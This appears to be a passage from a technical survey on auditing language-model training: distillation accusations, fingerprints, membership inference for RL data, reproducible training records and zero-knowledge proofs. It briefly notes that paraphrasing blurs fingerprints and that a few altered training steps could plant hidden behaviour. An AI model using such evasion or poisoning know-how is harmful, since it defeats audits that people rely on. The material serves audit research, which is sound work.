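These methods matter because governments and companies now publicly accuse others of distillation. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Stan, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The agencies say the companies used what they obtained to train their own systems (Bloomberg, *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*, 2026).

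The dispute is partly about whether distillation is acceptable. Reuters reported in November 2026 that in talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models.

The publicly reported evidence of distillation seems to concern access to the models rather than writing style. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists the alleged methods as direct use of the companies' interfaces, grey-market resellers, bulk purchases of premium subscriptions and extraction of the models' reasoning. The list does not mention similarities between the models' writing, although the agencies may have compared it too. Rawat and colleagues likewise say that AI companies' own detection systems rely mainly on request records,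 such as linked IP addresses, rather than on the suspected student's behaviour.

Records of requests can show that someone collected a model's outputs, but not that a developer trained on them. A fingerprint could help show the training. A match is supporting evidence rather than proof, because a developer can imitate a fingerprint by training on another model's outputs. A developer can also blur a fingerprint by paraphrasing the outputs before training on them, so the lack of a match doesn't rule out such training.

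An American company could run a stronger version of Rawat and colleagues' test than outsiders can, because it has the full reasoning that it hides from its models' users. The test worked for R1 because that kind of text was available. The company would still need token probabilities from the suspected student and a suitable earlier checkpoint, so the test is most practical against companies that publish the weights of successive models.

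## Auditing which training a model received

A matching fingerprint can point to a model's teacher, but it doesn't show which training methods the developer used. In 2022, many people used the writing style of one of OpenAI's models to infer how it had been trained, and they were wrong.

### The case of text-davinci-002

Users found OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strangely predictable compared with the original GPT-3. When asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, GPT-3 spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The newer model also seemed to answer odd questions, such as whether bugs are real, with the same remark that there is no single answer. Many users attributed this to RLHF. That was reasonable, because reinforcement learning often lowers entropy, and because OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT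 model and the company's InstructGPT paper described RLHF.

In November 2022, OpenAI gave a different account in new documentation. It said it had trained text-davinci-002 by SFT alone, on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained using reinforcement learning with a reward model. When researchers repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003, they did not find the preference for 97. Across several prompts, they found no consistent difference in entropy between the base, SFT and RLHF models.

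Some of the original evidence was also weaker than it had looked. When asked in a replication whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave a 36% probability to an evasive opening and about 50% to a plain yes. It kept ending one story with the narrator leaving, but the original GPT-3, sampled at a low temperature, ended the story the same way in six of ten continuations.

Others defended the link between RLHF and mode collapse, objecting that next-token entropy can miss the kind of sameness users notice. For example, OpenAI once trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt. One experienced user found text-davinci-003's poems more alike than text-davinci-002's, despite the entropy results.

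Text-davinci-002 may also have inherited its habits from other models. OpenAI described this kind of training as distilling the best outputs of all its models, and those may have included models trained with RLHF. But if RLHF caused the preference for 97, it is odd that text-davinci-003 did not share it.

There is a theoretical reason why outputs alone could not settle the question. Suppose a developer samples responses from a reference model and keeps each one with probability $a(x,y)$, the chance that raters give it the top score. The optimum for SFT on the kept responses is

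$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,a(x,y).$$

SFT on highly rated outputs can leave the same trace as RLHF, even in a perfectly trained model. If a model is trained on only its top-scoring outputs, the probability of each output is scaled by $a$, its chance of getting the top score. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has the same optimum if the reward is $r = \beta \log a$. For example, if one joke gets the top score 60% of the time and another 20%, the filter triples the odds of the first joke relative to the second. RLHF at $\beta = 0.1$ does the same if the reward gap is 0.11. OpenAI's recipe differed somewhat because it mixed outputs from several models with human examples.

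### Four claims about training

An audit could try to establish any of four claims, which are roughly in order of difficulty:

- The model went through some kind of post-training. Samples of its text are usually enough.
- The model went through a particular stage, such as RLHF. Text gives weak evidence, and a good test needs checkpoints from before and after the stage.
- The developer used a particular algorithm, such as DPO or PPO. The clearest differences that researchers have found are inside the models, so an auditor would need the weights and the starting model.
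- The developer trained on particular data. The tests generally need token probabilities, and some also need an earlier checkpoint.

The simplest sign of post-training is that a model answers a question and stops, whereas a base model tends to keep generating text. This sign is not conclusive, because a company could put a base model behind a hidden prompt containing a few worked answers, and many base models now train on instruction data late in pretraining.

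An auditor who has token probabilities can run a more specific test by checking whether the model is more certain on its own text than on other models' text. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a clear gap only in larger post-trained models, so the test could miss post-training in a small model.

### How much one trace proves

To see how far a trace can support the claim that a model went through RLHF, suppose the trace appears in 90% of models trained with RLHF and 60% of models trained only with SFT. (These numbers are invented.) If $T$ stands for finding the trace, Bayes' rule gives

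$$\frac{P(\text{RLHF}\mid T)}{P(\text{SFT only}\mid T)} = \frac{P(\text{RLHF})}{P(\text{SFT only})}\times\frac{P(T\mid \text{RLHF})}{P(T\mid \text{SFT only})}.$$

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. An auditor who began with even odds would therefore end with odds of 1.5 to 1, or a probability of only 60%. A missing trace would be more informative, because its likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 would lower the probability of RLHF from 50% to 20%.

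Several traces together can give stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. Eight independent traces, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 50% to 96%. Low entropy, a favourite number and a favourite metaphor are probably not independent, because all three can come from the same concentration of probability. If they always occurred together, finding all three would be no stronger evidence than finding one.

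The 60% rate among SFT-only models is the hardest rate to keep low. SFT can produce the trace without RLHF, as Jang and colleagues' results for Mistral's 7B Instruct model suggest. SFT can also pass on the trace from a teacher trained with RLHF, so the test becomes less useful as this kind of distillation becomes more common. Suppose 40% of SFT-only models learned from such teachers and show the trace 90% of the time, while the rest show it 40% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 60%. If 80% had such teachers, the overall rate would be 80%, and finding the trace would raise a 50% probability of RLHF to only 53%.

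An auditor can't identify the training stage from the size of a trace either. Someone who saw only the final Think and Instruct models that Karouzos and colleagues studied could not have worked out which stage had reduced each model's diversity the most.

The rates are also hard to estimate, because few developers publish enough about their models. If the trace appeared in 9 of 10 RLHF models and 6 of 10 SFT-only models, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the two true rates were equal. Many of the available checkpoints come from a single developer, Ai2, so they count as fewer independent samples.

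An auditor who has checkpoints from before and after a training stage can avoid most of these problems. The earlier checkpoint contains whatever the model inherited, so the auditor only needs to examine the change between the two. But the auditor has to trust the developer's description of each checkpoint.

### Identifying the algorithm

The branching factor did not separate DPO from PPO in Yang and colleagues' experiments. If the two left clearly different traces, an auditor could go further and identify which algorithm was used.

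Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied the models' internal activity instead. They trained each of three instruction-tuned models, with three to four billion parameters, using six preference algorithms: DPO, PPO, GRPO and the less common KTO, SimPO and ORPO. For each trained model, they fitted a simple classifier to tell preferred responses from rejected ones based on that activity.

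Compared with the starting model, the classifier generally worked better after KTO and GRPO, about as well after PPO and SimPO, and worse after DPO and ORPO in two of the three model families. An algorithm's effects varied between families, so an auditor would probably have to train comparison models from the same starting point as the suspected model. The algorithms also used different versions of the same preference dataset, which may explain some of the differences.

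The models' scores on a chat benchmark differed much less. For Qwen3-4B, five of the six algorithms gave averages between 7.28 and 7.39 out of 10, compared with 7.35 for the starting model. ORPO lowered Qwen3-4B's average to 5.41 and Llama 3.2 3B's from 6.33 to 2.12. These drops would make the ORPO models easy to pick out, but a badly chosen training setting could equally damage a model.

Benchmark scores measure quality rather than style, so a classifier might still recognise the training algorithm from a model's text. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues tried to build one. A fair test would involve training several base models with each algorithm on identical data, then checking whether the classifier can identify the algorithm when the text comes from a base model that was not used to train the classifier. It would also need several random seeds for each algorithm, because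 a change of seed alone can make models distinguishable.

### Tests for reinforcement learning data

The owner of a private set of problems may want to know whether a developer trained on them. Researchers who compare models need to know whether test questions leaked into the training data. Membership inference tests try to distinguish members, the items that were in the training data, from non-members.

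SFT makes particular responses more likely, so a test for SFT data can look for text that the model predicts unusually well. RLVR offers no fixed response to look for, because the model writes its own answers and training reinforces whichever ones earn a reward. Two methods therefore look for other signs:

- Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, test whether a model can change its approach to a problem. They call the method Self-Critique.
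- Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare the model with its checkpoint from before RLVR. They call the method DIBA.

*WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, October 2026) tested twelve methods, including Self-Critique but not DIBA, on models trained at a realistic scale.

The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.5.

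| Test | Access needed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Critique, original study | Token probabilities | 0.70 and 0.64 (averages for two models) |
| DIBA | Token probabilities from the model and its pre-RLVR checkpoint, an answer checker, and some known members and non-members | 0.713 to 0.835 |
| Self-Critique, realistic scale | Token probabilities | 0.504 |
| Best of twelve methods, realistic scale | Token probabilities | 0.529 |

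(The last two rows are averages over SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning data.)

In Self-Critique, the model answers a problem, always picking the likeliest token. The auditor then shows the model its answer and asks for a different approach. If training rewarded one line of reasoning on that problem, the model should find it hard to leave. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the sequences of token entropies in the two answers, with zeros added to the shorter one for the comparison. The score is

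$$\cos(E_1,E_2)\times\frac{\min(|E_1|,|E_2|)}{\max(|E_1|,|E_2|)},$$

where $|E|$ is the original length of an answer. A high score suggests that the problem was in the training data. The method needs little access, because the probabilities of the three likeliest tokens at each position work nearly as well as the full distribution.

The evidence for Self-Critique comes from small tests. Two of the four problem sets had only 30 problems, half of them members. An AUC of 0.72 on such a set has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true value could be barely above 0.5. Tao and colleagues don't report how many members the method catches at a fixed false-positive rate. They report F1, which combines the share of members caught with the share of flagged problems that are members. Self-Critique's F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.76 in the main tests, but flagging every problem would score 0.67.

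Exposure during pretraining also interferes with the method. On GSM8K, which probably leaked into many models' pretraining data, the AUC was 0.59. It rose to 0.88 on the 10% of problems that showed the least sign of earlier exposure. A model can apparently stick to an answer for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning.

### What an earlier checkpoint adds

DIBA samples eight answers to each prompt from both the final model and the earlier checkpoint. It records how often each model is right and how far their token probabilities differ. One of its measures compares the probability $\rho$ times as high under the earlier checkpoint as under the final model, and averages

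$$\rho - \log\rho - 1$$

over the tokens of the final model's answers. This is zero where the two models agree and positive where they differ. A classifier trained on known members and non-members then combines the measures into a single score.

In the main tests, on Qwen2.5 models trained on competition mathematics, DIBA correctly flagged between 7.3% and 15.4% of the prompts that were in the training data, at a reported false-positive rate of 0.1%. If these figures are accurate, a positive result is strong evidence that a prompt was used in training. At 7.3%, the likelihood ratio is 73, so if one in a hundred candidate prompts was in the training data, a positive result would raise the probability from 1% to 42%.

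The false-positive rate is less certain than it looks, because the results appear to rest on 508 prompts, and 0.1% of the non-members is less than one prompt. If half the prompts were non-members and the test flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 6, and the same positive result would raise the probability only to 6%.

DIBA works only on prompts that changed the model's behaviour. When both models always answered correctly, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.55, because there was nothing left for training to improve. On prompts where performance was neither perfect nor zero in both models, its AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. The false positives were mostly easy prompts that the model hadn't been trained on but had still improved on, presumably by learning from similar ones.

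Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on models from one RLVR algorithm, using either GRPO or DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. The classifier transferred fairly well to models of another size, but poorly to models trained with the other algorithm. This suggests that the two algorithms change a model's behaviour in different ways, although nobody used the difference to identify them. An auditor who doesn't know which algorithm a developer used may therefore not be able to rely on the classifier. Self-Critique, in contrast, had an AUC of 0.60 or 0.61 after PPO, GRPO and DAPO, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

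Audits are much weaker when they have access only to text. When another model paraphrased the answers but kept the final results, DIBA's AUC fell from 0.712 to 0.545 for the smaller model trained with GRPO.

### Why detection fails at scale

To reproduce realistic conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models on 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs or 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts. For each stage and each of four subjects, they held 250 examples out of training (non-members) and compared them with 250 training examples (members) from the same source.

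SFT data were the easiest to detect, with a top AUC of 0.618 on general questions. On reinforcement learning data, none of the twelve methods averaged above 0.51 across the four subjects, which is indistinguishable from guessing, although the members included only prompts that gave the model something to learn from, which should have made them easier to detect.

The main difference from earlier studies is probably how many times the model sees its training data. Realistic post-training goes through the data once or twice, whereas the runs behind DIBA's results made up to 60 passes. Liu and colleagues found that DIBA was near chance early in training and improved as the model's advantage on its training prompts grew. It is therefore unclear how well DIBA would work after a single pass over a large dataset.

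Dataset size also affects detection. Zhang and colleagues repeated SFT with 10,000 to 200,000 examples, keeping other settings fixed. With 100,000 examples, their best method identified fewer than 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would identify 5%. A positive result would therefore have a likelihood ratio below 2, not much better than the invented trace.

A reference model helped in some of these smaller runs. With 100,000 SFT examples, subtracting the base model's score raised the AUC of one method from 0.50 to 0.73. In the full SFT run, the same kind of correction added at most 0.02 to any method's average.

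Unsuitable comparison texts can make a failed test look successful. In one comparison, a standard method separated programming examples from general questions with an AUC of 0.91 by detecting their subject, even though neither group had been in the training data. A publisher that compares its own articles with unrelated web pages could make the same mistake.

### From single texts to whole collections

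A test that is too weak to show whether a model was trained on a single text may still work on a large collection. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.53 and its scores are independent and roughly normal. Comparing about 1,400 suspected texts with 1,400 texts known to be outside the training data would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the 5% level.

This works only if the comparison texts match extremely closely. On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of matched texts, simple classifiers that never used the model averaged 0.52 to 0.53, though only after the researchers picked the best of nine. If part of that came from a real difference between the texts, a large enough collection would produce a significant result even if the model had never been trained on it.

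Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out the conditions for controlling false accusations. The auditor starts by assuming that a document was not in the training data, then compares its score $s$ with the scores of $n$ known non-members. If $k$ of them score at least as high as $s$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{n+1}.$$

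With 99 known non-members, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the auditor needs more non-members to get stronger evidence. If an unused document is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, a test with a 5% threshold wrongly flags it as training data at most 5% of the time.

The framework can also test a collection as a whole or list suspected documents while limiting the expected share of false positives in the list. These guarantees weaken if the known non-members differ from the suspected texts in subject, date or style. For fine-tuning data, the auditor needs token probabilities from the suspected model and its starting model, along with some known members to train the scoring rule. In practice, the auditor may be able to get these only with the developer's cooperation.

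### What training records certify

A cooperative developer can publish a record of the training, so that outsiders don't have to infer it from outputs. Projects such as OLMo and Apertus release their data, code and checkpoints. But someone who repeats the training with these materials will still get slightly different weights. Computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which differs between chips. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a small mismatch comes from rounding or from undisclosed data.

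In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity for one 1.6-billion-parameter model. They fixed the order of every calculation, the random numbers and the order of the data, so that any training step gives identical results on different kinds of hardware. They published the full pretraining dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that it matches the record to the last bit.

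Replaying the entire run on one such machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people check different steps. The checks need to cover every step because an attacker may need only a few training examples to plant hidden behaviour. If auditors replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 99% chance of missing a single altered step, and a 37% chance of missing all of them if a hundred were altered.

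If every step matches, the record establishes that the declared data and code produced the final weights. This settles claims about the stages, algorithms and data used in the training it covers. It doesn't establish who wrote the training texts, so a developer could still label another model's outputs as human writing. Open-1B's record covers only pretraining. A similar record of reinforcement learning would have to reproduce every response the model generated during training and every reward it received.

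### What cryptographic proofs certify

A company that wants to keep its weights and data secret could instead offer a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces an auditor that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the private inputs. In principle, a company could prove that a declared algorithm and a particular dataset produced its model, but this takes too much computation to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image network.

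Their own system proves much less about training but requires far less computation. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses some test texts. The company calculates the model's score on them, such as its average loss, and proves that the committed weights produced that score. Because the weights are fixed first, the company can't tune the model to the chosen texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second.

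The proof certifies the score, but not how the model was trained to achieve it. If a DPO model and a PPO model had the same loss on the auditor's texts, both companies could give equally valid proofs. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could treat a low loss on a single text as a sign that the text was in the training data. The proof would guarantee that the loss is correct, but inferring membership from it would be as unreliable as in the realistic benchmark.

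Such proofs could still make some output tests possible on closed models. The system can compare two committed checkpoints, as Rawat and colleagues' test for distillation requires. Their test measures how much the loss on a candidate teacher's text changes between an earlier checkpoint and the suspected student. A company could supply this number without revealing either set of weights. The auditor would still need separate evidence, such as a training record, that the earlier checkpoint was the student's starting point and that the committed student is the model the company sells.
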